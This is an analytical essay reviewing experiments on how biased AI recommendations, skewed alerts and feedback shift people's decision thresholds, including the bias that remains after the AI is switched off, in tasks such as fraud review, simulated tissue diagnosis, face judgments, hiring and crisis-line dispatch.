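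Blocks without feedback had no reliable effect on the next block. So an operator who learns how her cases ended may be more likely to carry a threshold over to later work than one who doesn't. The study is a limited model of alerts because the second task was nearly identical to the first and no machine took part. Participants chose how many blocks to do, and only one of them was a dermatologist.

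Without feedback, low prevalence can push the threshold the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. Levari and colleagues named this prevalence-induced concept change. People keep looking for the same thing, but they accept less clear examples of it as clear ones become rarer.

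Lyu and colleagues (2021) found that feedback largely determines which effect appears. With the same set of images, people became stricter about reporting a target when targets were rare if they learned the answer after every trial, and tended to become more lenient if they did not. The shift toward leniency was less reliable. In Wolfe's skin pictures, the average threshold without feedback fell only from 0.34 to 0.31 when melanomas became rare, a change too small to distinguish from chance. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* adds that feedback has this influence when people do not already know how common the target is.

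Skewed alerts could therefore make an operator quicker to suspect either group, depending on whether she learns how her cases end. Suppose she finds many frauds in group A and few in group B. If she learns the outcomes, she should come to accept weaker evidence against A. If she doesn't, she might start to see fraud in B's borderline claims, because she sees so few clear frauds there.

Most operators are somewhere in between, because they seldom hear about the problems they missed. Wolfe describes experiments by Han and Dobbins in which people told that their misses were correct became stricter, and people told that their false alarms were correct became more lenient. An operator who misses a fraud that nobody discovers gets much the same impression as if she had been told she was right. If she misses more frauds in B, the lack of correction could make her even stricter about B.

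### How a false rate changes two groups' results

The benefits office example shows how much difference a shifted threshold could make. Fraud is equally common in both groups, at 5%, but an operator who corrected her counts using the software's overall sensitivity would estimate the rate at 6.7% in A and 3.3% in B. Suppose the office withdraws the software and she judges every claim herself. Her ability to tell fraudulent claims from honest ones (d′) is 2 in both groups, and she considers a missed fraud and a false accusation equally bad.

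Measure the evidence in a claim in standard deviations above the average honest claim, so that the average fraudulent claim is at 2. If she believes that a share p of claims are fraudulent, the threshold that should minimise her errors is

x = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′

For group A, (1 − p)/p is 14, so x = 1 + ln(14)/2 = 2.32. This threshold is 0.32 standard deviations above the average fraudulent claim, and 37% of a bell curve lies above that point, so she catches 37% of the frauds in A. The threshold is 2.32 standard deviations above the average honest claim, and 1.0% of honest claims exceed it. The same steps give the other columns.

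| | Group A | Group B | Either group, if she knew the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate she believes in | 6.7% | 3.3% | 5% |
| Odds that a claim is honest | 14 to 1 | 29 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Threshold (x) | 2.32 | 2.68 | 2.47 |
| Frauds she catches | 37% | 25% | 32% |
| Honest claims she judges fraudulent | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Frauds caught per 1,000 claims | 18.7 | 12.4 | 15.9 |
| False accusations per 1,000 claims | 9.7 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

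An honest claimant in A is now nearly three times as likely to be falsely accused as an honest claimant in B. But her total errors over the 2,000 claims barely change, at about 82 compared with 81 if she had known the true rate. She makes more false accusations in A but misses fewer frauds there, and the reverse happens in B, so the changes almost exactly cancel out. A manager who tracked only her accuracy would see nothing wrong. Her records would show 50% more frauds in A than in B, even with no software involved.

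The low catch rates follow from treating the two errors as equally bad when fraud is rare. An office that minded missed frauds more would want lower thresholds for both groups, but the gap between them would still be 0.36. The gap would double if d′ were 1, because people have more reason to rely on their expectations when the evidence is weak. These are the best thresholds for someone with her beliefs, and a real operator might not shift her thresholds this much.

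She could end up with the same thresholds without ever estimating how common fraud was in either group, if they followed how often she had found it, though it is less certain that they would. In her old queue she confirmed 40 frauds in A and 20 in B, but 29.6% of the flagged claims were fraudulent in both groups. Her thresholds would therefore differ between the groups if they followed the number of frauds, but not if they followed the share of reviewed claims that were fraudulent. In the experiments with two kinds of target, the rarer kind made up a smaller share of the whole stream, which suggests that numbers might matter, but those targets had no visible group label that let people keep separate tallies.

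Carry-over from alerts can harm both groups even if she applies the same threshold to each. Fraud made up 29.6% of the queue, about six times its share of all claims, and the threshold suited to that rate is about 1.43. If she kept using it after the software was removed, she would catch 71% of frauds but wrongly judge 7.6% of honest claims fraudulent. That is about 72 false accusations per 1,000 claims in each group, compared with 6 at the correct threshold. This assumes that flagged and unflagged claims give her the same kind of evidence.

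She might readjust fairly quickly if she learned how her cases turned out. When Wolfe and Van Wert changed prevalence gradually over 1,000 trials, people's thresholds seemed to depend on the most recent two or three dozen.

### Recommendations that lower the threshold

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such shifts in people working with AI. They gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. The puzzles included words that suggested themes that were not there. A control group worked alone. Three groups saw a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4, by itself, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Benk and Miller fixed the AI's outputs in advance so that 70% of its recommendations were right. Everyone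 did ten training puzzles with feedback and ten test puzzles without.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in their ability to tell real themes from false ones. But those who saw recommendations required less evidence. Compared with the control group, their threshold (c) was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation, and 0.21 lower with the exploration tools. The threshold was 0.09 lower in the group that explored without a recommendation, but that difference could be due to chance. All these shifts are smaller than the gap of 0.36 between A and B in the benefits office.

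Lowering the threshold may have helped. The control group was very strict (c = 1.16, where 0 is neutral), so if themes were present about as often as absent, the recommendations moved people closer to the best threshold. The worry for an employer is that the usual measure of performance did not show that the balance of errors had changed.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task improved how well people told themes apart but did not affect their threshold. However, their participants were lay people, and the expertise was in word puzzles. Wolfe's medical students recognised melanomas better than others did but showed the same carry-over, which is consistent with Benk and Miller's conclusion.

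Thresholds fell further between training and test in the two groups that saw recommendations, with or without an explanation, but not in the control group or the group without recommendations. The drop may reflect learning, or participants may have simply followed the AI when it marked a theme as present, since it was still giving recommendations during the test. A third set of puzzles with the recommendations switched off would have been needed to distinguish these explanations.

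## Laboratory evidence on what remains after a biased AI is switched off

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people who have been following a biased AI return to their own judgment once it is gone. Participants classified samples with the help of an AI that kept making the same mistake, then continued without it.

### An AI that was always wrong about one kind of sample

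Each sample was a square of 2,500 cells, some dark pink and some light yellow, which stood for human tissue. Participants had to decide whether each sample showed an invented disease called Lindsay Syndrome. A sample was positive if most of its cells were dark and negative if most were light. The colours meant the opposite for half the participants, but the account below describes everyone as having this version. Before starting, participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly.

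The first two experiments used 60 samples in the main task, ten each with 80%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 30% and 20% dark cells. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation in a label above every sample. The labels, which Vicente and Matute had written themselves, were right for 50 samples but wrongly marked all ten samples with 40% dark cells as positive. None of those ten appeared among the first ten samples, so participants had time to start trusting the AI.

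If a positive label counts as an alert, this AI had a sensitivity of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 33% (10 of the 30 healthy samples) and a precision of 75%. For participants with the reversed colours, it raised no false alarms but missed a third of the diseased samples. The published averages combine both versions.

In Experiment 1, the 85 psychology students who had the AI misjudged an average of 2.2 of the ten critical samples, while the 84 students without it misjudged 0.7. The AI was on throughout, so this difference shows only that people followed it.

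Experiment 2 added a test of carry-over. After the 60 samples, all 199 online participants classified 25 more with no AI. The assisted group misjudged 35% of the critical samples while the AI was on and 18% after it went off. People who never had the AI misjudged 6% in the first phase and 5% in the second. Because both groups judged the same samples at the same stage, the difference of 13 percentage points in the second phase measures carry-over.

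Five of the 25 new samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells. The instructions gave no answer for these, and the AI had never labelled one. People who had worked with the AI called 58% of them positive, compared with 43% in the other group, so the bias had spread beyond the advice they could remember.

In Experiment 3, 197 people judged 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, in either order, and the screen showed whether the AI was on. Those who used the AI first misjudged 37% of the critical samples with it and 33% without it. They also called 74% of the evenly mixed samples positive, compared with 53% for people who judged such samples before using the AI.

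The carry-over looks larger here, but the comparison is weaker because the other group had the AI by the second phase, which left no group that had never used it. The 33% therefore has to be compared with the 7% that the other group misjudged in the first phase. Practice or tiredness could have changed that 7% by the second phase, but the unassisted group in Experiment 2 barely changed between phases.

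Vicente and Matute also say that errors did not fall significantly when the AI was switched off in Experiment 3. That result depends on a strict correction for the many pairs of averages they compared. Tested alone, the fall from the last five critical samples with the AI to the first five without it would have been clearly significant (p ≈ 0.005). Some of the errors therefore probably came from following the AI, as in Experiment 2.

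Still, the difference between 18% and 33% is unlikely to be due to chance. One possible reason for it is that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the samples in Experiment 3 and a sixth in Experiment 2, so the mistaken pattern made up a larger share of what participants saw in Experiment 3. The experiments were not designed to test this.

In Experiment 3, doing the task alone first did not stop people from following the AI's mistakes. Their error rate on the critical samples rose from 7% to 37% when the AI was switched on, the same rate as for people who had it from the start. The experiment does not show whether this practice would have reduced carry-over, because these participants never returned to working alone.

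Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes. In Experiment 2, 58% of those who had used it said they had detected errors, and in Experiment 3, 81% of all participants did. If the same share noticed in both halves of Experiment 3, the 19% who did not notice could account for at most 19 of the 33 percentage points of error after the AI was switched off, even if they misjudged every critical sample. The remaining errors would have come from people who knew that the AI was sometimes wrong, which is much less useful than knowing which samples it got wrong.

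### Medical students and a threshold that moved

Medical students might be more careful with a diagnosis, even an invented one. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) gave the task from Experiment 2 to 86 first- and third-year medical students. The students got no feedback and weren't told how accurate the AI was. Half had the AI for the first 60 samples, and nobody had it for the last 25.

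The results were much the same. The table shows the share of critical samples that each group misjudged. The last column gives the difference between the groups after the AI was switched off, as a share of the difference while it was on.

| | With the AI | After the AI | Comparison group, first phase | Comparison group, second phase | Difference that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2 (online) | 35% | 18% | 6% | 5% | 45% |
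| Experiment 3 (online) | 37% | 33% | 7% | now had the AI | 87% |
| Medical students | 35% | 26% | 1% | 1% | 74% |

(For Experiment 3, the last column uses 7% as the comparison for both phases.)

The students who had used the AI also called 76% of the evenly mixed samples positive, compared with 39% in the comparison group. After the AI was switched off, their error rate on the remaining samples, which it had always labelled correctly, was about 0%, compared with 2% in the comparison group. Vicente and colleagues describe this as modest upskilling.

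The gain is small enough to doubt. Each group gave 645 answers to these samples, so 2% is about 13 mistakes, and a few students could have made most of them. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the published tests treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. This makes small differences look more certain than they are, but it matters less for the 25-point difference on the critical samples.

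They also suggest that a single change could explain both the new errors and the gain. The AI's labels fit a rule that calls a sample positive if more than about 35% of its cells are dark, instead of more than 50%. A student who adopts this rule will call both the critical samples and the evenly mixed ones positive. She will also be less likely to misjudge a sample with 60% dark cells, because it is farther from her cutoff than from the correct one, even though she is no better at telling samples apart.

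Vicente and Matute give figures for each type of sample, which can be used to check this idea. Samples with 60% and 40% dark cells lie on opposite sides of the correct boundary and equally far from it. If the first are treated as true cases and the second as healthy ones, the figures give the two measures from signal detection theory: d′, the ability to tell them apart, and c, the position of the threshold.

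| Judgments without the AI | 60% dark, called positive | 40% dark, called positive | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2, after using the AI | 98% | 18% | 3.0 | −0.57 |
| Experiment 2, never used it | 97% | 5% | 3.5 | −0.12 |
| Experiment 3, after using the AI | 99% | 33% | 2.8 | −0.94 |
| Experiment 3, before using it | 96% | 7% | 3.2 | −0.14 |

The threshold (c) was lower by about 0.45 in Experiment 2 and 0.8 in Experiment 3. Both shifts are larger than those Benk and Miller found while their AI was still giving recommendations, and larger than the gap of 0.36 between the two groups of claimants in the benefits office. Both shifts are rough estimates, because small changes in rates near 0% or 100% change c a lot.

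The ability to tell samples apart (d′) also seems to have dropped a little, but this may not reflect a loss of skill. Averaging over people with different thresholds makes d′ look lower than it is for any of them, and thresholds differed greatly here. In Experiment 3, answers to the five evenly mixed samples varied so much between people, and so little within each person, that most of those who had used the AI must have given all or nearly all five the same label. Errors on the critical samples were also far more unequal than chance would produce. The average of 33% seems to combine some people who adopted most of the AI's rule with others who adopted little or none of it.

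In Experiment 2 and among the medical students, people who made more of the same errors as the AI also rated it as more helpful and more accurate. Trust may have caused the errors, but adopting the AI's rule may also have increased trust, since anyone who judges by that rule will find the AI nearly always right.

### A learned rule, a slow return to checking, or less effort

Vicente and Matute consider two explanations for the errors that remained. Participants may have learned a new rule from the AI's labels, or they may have stopped examining the samples closely while the AI was on and needed time to start again when it went off. The bias would be likely to outlast the first few minutes of independent work only under the first explanation.

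If people made these errors because they were slow to resume checking, the errors should have faded as they kept working. In Experiment 3, the error rate did not change significantly between the first five critical samples without the AI and the last five. With only ten samples, though, a slow decline could easily go unnoticed.

The direction of the errors is better evidence. A person who isn't looking carefully should misjudge samples with 60% dark cells about as often as samples with 40%. Yet after using the AI, people in Experiment 2 misjudged 18% of the samples with 40% dark cells and only 2% of those with 60%. In Experiment 3, the figures were 33% and 1%. People in Experiment 3 also misjudged 5% of samples with 30% dark cells, which the AI had always labelled correctly, and almost none with 70%. A lowered threshold would produce such one-sided errors, but inattention or deskilling alone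 would not.

A third possibility is that people try less hard after an AI has helped them. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, using an AI that gave correct answers. In their first experiment, participants did 12 fraction problems either alone or with a chatbot that had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

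Part of that difference may have come from how the researchers screened participants. They left out anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, and people with the chatbot could pass this test without being able to do fractions. In a second experiment, with 585 people, the researchers screened everyone beforehand, and the difference shrank. People who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the problems, compared with 77% for the others. They skipped 10%, compared with 7%, but that difference could have been chance. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the chatbot solved 76% of the final problems and skipped 8%, while the others solved 89% and skipped 1%.

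Liu and colleagues have good evidence that ten or fifteen minutes of AI help can make people do worse immediately afterwards, and weaker evidence that this happens because they give up more easily. In the second experiment, the decline was concentrated among people who said they had mostly asked the chatbot for answers. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may have differed from the rest in other ways.

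Lower effort could have contributed to the errors in the tissue task, but it can explain why they skewed in one direction only if participants had also learned a bias. The two may well work together, because someone who looks less closely has weaker evidence and so has more reason to rely on what she expects. A tired participant who has learned the AI's rule could then make more of the AI's errors than an alert one who has learned the same rule.

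Participants' own earlier answers, as well as the AI's labels, may have contributed to the bias. A participant who has called similar samples positive ten times might keep doing so to stay consistent. Either way, an employer is left with biased judgments after the AI is gone, but if consistency is part of the cause, correcting the AI's old labels might not be enough to correct her judgments.

The participants may have had good reason to trust the AI. The medical students knew only that it existed to help doctors detect the disease early. It agreed with them on every easy sample and disagreed on one kind of harder sample. They could have wondered whether they were misjudging those samples, and nobody told them otherwise. But they had an explicit rule, and the comparison group applied it to the same samples with almost no errors.

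### Useful lessons from an AI

People can learn correct rules from an AI as well as mistaken ones. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) looked for useful learning in 289 medical students doing another simulated diagnostic task, in an experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. Some of the cases depended on a hidden criterion. Of the students who had an AI, 70 saw only its advice, 94 also saw how confident it was, and 57 found out after every case whether they and the AI had been right. All of these students then worked without the AI.

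| Correct answers without the AI | Advice only | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with the hidden criterion (30) | 48% | 46% | 56% |
| Cases with known criteria (40) | 78% | 80% | 74% |
| All cases (70) | 65% | 66% | 66% |

Cabitza and Vicente take the better score on the hidden criterion as a sign that students with feedback had learned something about diagnosis. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues confirm the difference but question this explanation. The right answer to every case with the hidden criterion was "positive", so students who had merely become readier to say "positive" would also do better on those cases. They would probably do worse on some of the others, as the students with feedback did. Compared with students who saw only advice, those with feedback got a little over two more of the 30 cases with the hidden criterion right, and between one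 and two fewer of the other 40.

The experiment shows that how an AI gives advice can affect what people do later without it. The researchers assigned students by birth month, which is probably close to random for this purpose. But the experiment leaves open whether feedback made the students better at diagnosis or only changed their threshold.

### Judgments that shift while the AI is still on

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found that people can pick up a bias even when they always answer before seeing the AI's answer. They began by showing 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asking whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time.

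The researchers then trained a neural network on these answers, and it answered "sad" for 65% of new sets. When they trained it on the true answers instead, it was accurate and almost unbiased, so the extra bias came from how it used the human answers. A network is trained to predict the label, and when labels are inconsistent and the picture gives little help, the best prediction is whichever label is more common. To confirm this, they trained the network on random labels of which 53% were "sad", and it called every set sad.

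Next, 50 new people worked with the network that had learned from human answers. They judged 150 sets alone and said "sad" 49.9% of the time. For the following 300 sets, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. When the two answers differed, they changed theirs about a third of the time.

More importantly, participants' first answers shifted toward "sad". The share of "sad" answers rose from 50.7% in the first block with the AI to 61.4% in the last, averaging 56.3%. Participants gave these answers before seeing the AI's view of each set, so they could not have been copying it.

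Checking accuracy might not reveal a shift of this size. The first 50 people were right about 63% of the time. If the new participants were equally good at telling sad sets from happy ones, answering "sad" 61.4% of the time would mean their threshold for that answer had dropped by about 0.3, which would reduce their accuracy by less than one percentage point.

However, the AI was still present in this task. Participants knew that its answer would appear a moment after their own, and some may have started giving the answer they expected it to give. Others may have decided that sad sets were more common, which would be sensible if they thought the AI was accurate. They never judged faces again after the AI had gone. The experiment therefore shows that people learned a pattern during use, but it does not measure carry-over as the tissue experiments do. (A further experiment by the same researchers,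 on race and gender, did test people after exposure had ended.)

Glickman and Sharot also varied the source of the answers participants saw and what they believed the source was. Some participants saw answers from other humans, and some were told that an AI's answers came from a human or that humans' answers came from an AI.

| Whose answers they saw | What they were told | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in "sad" first answers |
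|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | Human | 17% | 3.9 points |
| Humans | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| Humans | Humans | 11% | 0.9 points (could be chance) |

People gave way to answers labelled "AI" about a third of the time, whether or not an AI had produced them. But human answers labelled "AI" raised the share of "sad" first answers by less than half as much as the real AI did. One reason is that the human answers were less biased, with about 55% of them "sad", so there was less bias to learn. The label also had an effect, since people learned less from the same AI when they thought it was a person. How often operators accept an AI's output would therefore be a poor guide to how much of its bias they learn.

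In another set of experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. They again answered first, then decided how much weight to give an algorithm before seeing its answer. Each person in a group of 120 did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always right, one overestimated by 25 percentage points on average, and one made random errors as large as the biased one's.

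When people worked with the biased algorithm, their own estimates went from being 0.6 points too high to 2.7 points too high. This was a small part of the algorithm's bias. But in a separate group of 50 people who worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks, the effect averaged 5.0 points and grew by about a point with each block.

The accurate algorithm reduced the average error in people's own estimates from 15.0 points to 13.5, and by 3.6 points in another group of 50 who worked only with that algorithm. Because it was always right, people who saw its answer were seeing the correct one, which few workplaces can provide after every case. People thought this algorithm had influenced them more than the others had, but the biased one had influenced them just as much.

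The learned bias may also have been easy to displace. The researchers varied the order in which the 120 participants used the algorithms, so many went straight from the biased one to another. Yet participants' estimates with the accurate and random algorithms were not reliably more biased than at the start. Thirty trials may be too few to leave a lasting effect, or the new algorithm's answers may have quickly corrected the bias. An operator whose system is switched off and not replaced would not get that correction.

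### From a few minutes of advice to months of alerts

In the tissue experiments and the fraction and reading problems, people worked without the AI straight after using it. Effects that last for minutes could disappear overnight, and Vicente and colleagues call for tests after a longer break. Wolfe's results with skin pictures suggest that a shifted threshold can last for days, but no AI was involved and the shift depended on feedback.

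Some beliefs that people acquire from an AI do last much longer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen (2026) with 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. Some talked with an AI that argued against the misconception, and others talked with an AI about something neutral. Immediately afterwards, belief in the misconception was 37 points lower on a 100-point scale in the first group than in the second. The difference was 30 points after ten days and 21 after two months.

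Most of that decline came from the neutral group, whose belief in the misconception fell by about 10 points over the two months. Those who had argued with the AI moved back toward their old belief by 6 points. More of the neutral group dropped out, so the exact split is uncertain. The study shows that a single session with an AI can change beliefs for months. But the AI gave people reasons, and an operator who absorbs a pattern from labels has none to remember. That might make the pattern easier to forget, or harder to notice and reject.

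The laboratory results are also hard to extrapolate to longer exposure. People's bias grew with each block in the experiments on faces and dots, and errors on the critical tissue samples increased while the AI was on. A year of alerts might therefore leave a much stronger effect than ten minutes of advice. But a year also gives an operator time to hear about mistakes, talk to colleagues and learn where the system fails.

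The tasks were deliberately simple and invented. Nobody had prior knowledge of Lindsay Syndrome, so any difference between the groups had to come from the experiment. Clinicians have years of training that might protect them from adopting an AI's bias. But anyone in the tissue task could have found the right answer by looking carefully, and people might adopt a mistaken rule more readily in real cases, which are often ambiguous.

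Alerts also differ from the advice in the tissue task, where the AI labelled every sample and participants could see where it drew the line between positive and negative. An operator who receives occasional alerts sees mostly the flagged cases and has to guess how the system classified the rest. She sees fewer examples of its classifications, and she may take the absence of an alert as reassurance or not think about it at all.

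The AIs in these experiments passed on their bias by giving wrong answers, which a participant in the tissue task could have caught by examining the sample. The moderator whose system scans only Arabic posts cannot detect the bias by checking individual alerts, because every alert may be correct. Wrong advice and a skewed selection of cases may therefore have different effects, and the experiments on tissue, faces and dots tested only wrong advice.

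The participants also learned to misread the evidence itself. They shifted their threshold for calling a sample positive, and did so for all patients alike. To treat one group more harshly than another, an operator also has to learn to connect the AI's errors to a personal characteristic, such as race or gender, that may have nothing to do with whether the problem is there.

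## Whether people take over a machine's bias about social groups

The people who judged tissue samples had no prior opinions about dark and light cells. Operators who make decisions about other people already have opinions about race, gender and religion, and many try not to discriminate. Both could affect how much of a system's bias they adopt. An alert that fits a stereotype may seem more believable than it should, while an operator who notices that most alerts concern one group may reject them.

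### Choosing job candidates with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to screen job applicants. In each round, a participant read a job description and five resumes and had four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Two candidates were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four were equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, which helped hide the study's purpose and showed which participants weren't paying attention. All the candidates were men, and their names and membership of student and ethnic associations indicated their race.

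Everyone did the first round without AI. In the next three rounds, which came in random order, the AI recommending candidates had no racial bias, a moderate bias or a severe one. The severely biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. To set the moderate bias, the researchers measured how often three real language models preferred white candidates, then used those rates either as they were or reversed.

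The analysis covered 1,526 choices by 528 people. Participants had to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate chose either one or two white men. The table gives the estimated share of choices with two white men.

| What the AI recommended | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate of each race | 49% | 54% |
| White candidates, moderate bias | 75% | 70% |
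| White candidates, severe bias | 90% | 85% |
| Non-white candidates, moderate bias | 25% | 23% |
| Non-white candidates, severe bias | 9% | 14% |

Without AI, people chose white and non-white candidates about equally often (the 41% could be chance). With a severely biased AI, about 90% of their choices matched its bias, whichever race it favoured.

The task made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. Participants chose three of four equally good candidates, so they could leave out someone the AI had not recommended without choosing a weaker group. The experiment therefore shows that people let a biased AI decide between equally good candidates, which is enough to produce serious discrimination if the AI always favors the same social group. It does not show that they would pass over a better candidate on the AI's advice.

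The study also shows only that people follow a biased AI while they use it. The round without AI always came first, so Wilson and colleagues never measured how people chose after the AI was gone. Their released data might still contain a hint, because some participants used the unbiased AI right after a severely biased one. If the biased round had changed how they chose, those whose AI had favoured white candidates should then have chosen more white candidates than those whose AI had done the opposite. But one round is very little exposure, so finding no difference would be almost no evidence about the effect of a year of alerts.

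Participants also took an implicit association test, in which people sort words and pictures as fast as they can. People get a higher score for associating white faces with high-status words if they sort faster when the two share a key than when white faces share a key with low-status words. Participants who took the test before choosing candidates chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often than those who took it afterwards. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change appeared in choices for low-status jobs instead.

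The University of Washington, where most of the team works, reported this as a 13% drop in bias and suggested that companies might use such tests in hiring training. The evidence for that is thin. The order of the tasks mattered overall, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Wilson and colleagues also did not report that the effect depended on what the AI recommended, so the test may have made people think about race without helping them resist a biased AI. People's test scores did not predict their choices either.

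### An instruction compared with a flag

Most alerts do not tell the operator what to do. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether leaving out instructions makes a biased system less harmful.

Researchers gave 438 clinicians and 516 other people eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Each summary described a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

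One group had no AI. The others had advice from either an unbiased version of the language model GPT-2 or a version that recommended the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received this advice as an instruction, such as to call for police help. Others saw only a flag saying that the model had identified a risk of violence, and no flag when the model favoured medical help.

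The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of calling the police for two groups of men. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of African-American men.

| Odds of calling the police | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American compared with white men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
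| Clinicians: Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Others: African-American compared with white men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Others: Muslim men compared with men whose religion was not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for biased instructions were significantly above 1, and none of the ratios for biased flags was. Concluding that flags produce less bias than instructions also requires the two sets of ratios to differ from each other by more than chance. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that they do for Muslim men. For African-American men, the difference could be due to chance, particularly among clinicians.

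There is much stronger evidence that people followed instructions more than flags. When the biased model instructed clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.8 times as high as when it recommended medical help. Biased flags had no detectable effect, with a ratio of 0.9.

Wording may not be the only reason. Participants who were given instructions got explicit advice on every call, including advice to send medical help. Participants who were given flags saw nothing on calls the model did not flag, and could have read that as reassurance or ignored it. A fairer test of wording would have displayed a message such as "no risk of violence found" on those calls.

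Flags also lose some of the benefit of a good system, because people without clinical training did not detectably respond to them even when the model was unbiased. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags (a ratio of 1.6) and ignored the biased model's, as a hospital would want. Adam and colleagues are unsure why, but they suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians found it unreasonable. If so, clinicians might not notice a system that flagged the right number of people overall but too many from one group.

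Participants may have been unusually careful because the summaries mentioned race and religion so openly. In one summary, a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues accept that a name, an accent or a photograph might have brought out biases that these descriptions did not.

As in the hiring study, the AI stayed on throughout. Clinicians might still learn a bias from weak flags, since even one who overrules every flag can see which callers the software keeps flagging. Softer wording may stop people from following the AI without stopping them from learning its bias, because following and learning did not rise and fall together in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces.

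### Judgments after the images stop

Glickman and Sharot came closer to measuring carry-over for social groups in an experiment with Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men, far above their share of the profession. In the United States, for example, 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

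On each of 100 trials, the experiment's 100 participants saw photographs of six people (a man and a woman from each of three groups, white, Asian and Black) and clicked on the one most likely to be a financial manager. Some then saw a series of the program's images, three at a time for a second and a half. The rest saw abstract patterns called fractals. Everyone then did the first task again, with no AI images on the screen.

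People who saw the AI's images of managers chose white men 32.4% of the time before seeing them and 38.2% after. Among people who saw fractals instead, the share went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The AI images therefore raised the share by about seven percentage points compared with the fractals. The size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error from one point to thirteen, but a follow-up experiment found the same effect.

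No individual image was wrong, since a financial manager can plausibly be a white man. The bias was in how many of the images showed white men. This makes the experiment a better model than the tissue task for cases like the moderator whose software scans only Arabic posts.

The participants may simply have updated an estimate. They were asked who was likely to hold a job, and anyone who assumed the images reflected the profession had a reason to choose white men more often. They knew that an AI had made the images, but that did not tell them how unrepresentative the images were. They also answered right after seeing the images, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the change lasts.

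*Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern. Across three studies with 1,881 people, the researchers simulated an image generator and controlled how many women and men appeared when participants asked for, say, a physicist. They then used an implicit association test to measure how strongly participants associated brilliance with men rather than women.

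Images that followed the stereotype did not strengthen participants' association of brilliance with men, compared with images of neutral objects such as DVDs. Images that went against the stereotype weakened the association in both studies that compared them with neutral objects. One explanation is that participants already held the association fairly strongly. They had seen many male physicists before the experiment, so a few more taught them little, while a page of female physicists surprised them. If so, skewed alerts would change an operator's associations most when they contradicted what she already expected.

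The two results can both be right because the studies measured different things. A person can revise her estimate of who works in finance without sorting words any faster on an association test. An unchanged score on such a test is also weak evidence that decisions would stay the same, because these scores did not predict whom Wilson and colleagues' participants chose.

### Teaching a bias or licensing one

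People in the hiring and hotline studies were even-handed until they had advice from a biased AI. The advice may have given them a new bias, or it may have given them an excuse to act on one they had been holding back.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) gives the main evidence for licensing. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But in the second study, they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It was about as strong for the expert's advice as for the algorithm's,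 so a machine may be only one of many sources that can give people an excuse to act on a stereotype.

The evidence for licensing is weaker among officials. In a third study, with Dutch civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find selective adherence. They ran the study soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that discriminated against families claiming childcare benefits, and they suggest the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study cannot show whether these officials would have behaved differently before the scandal.

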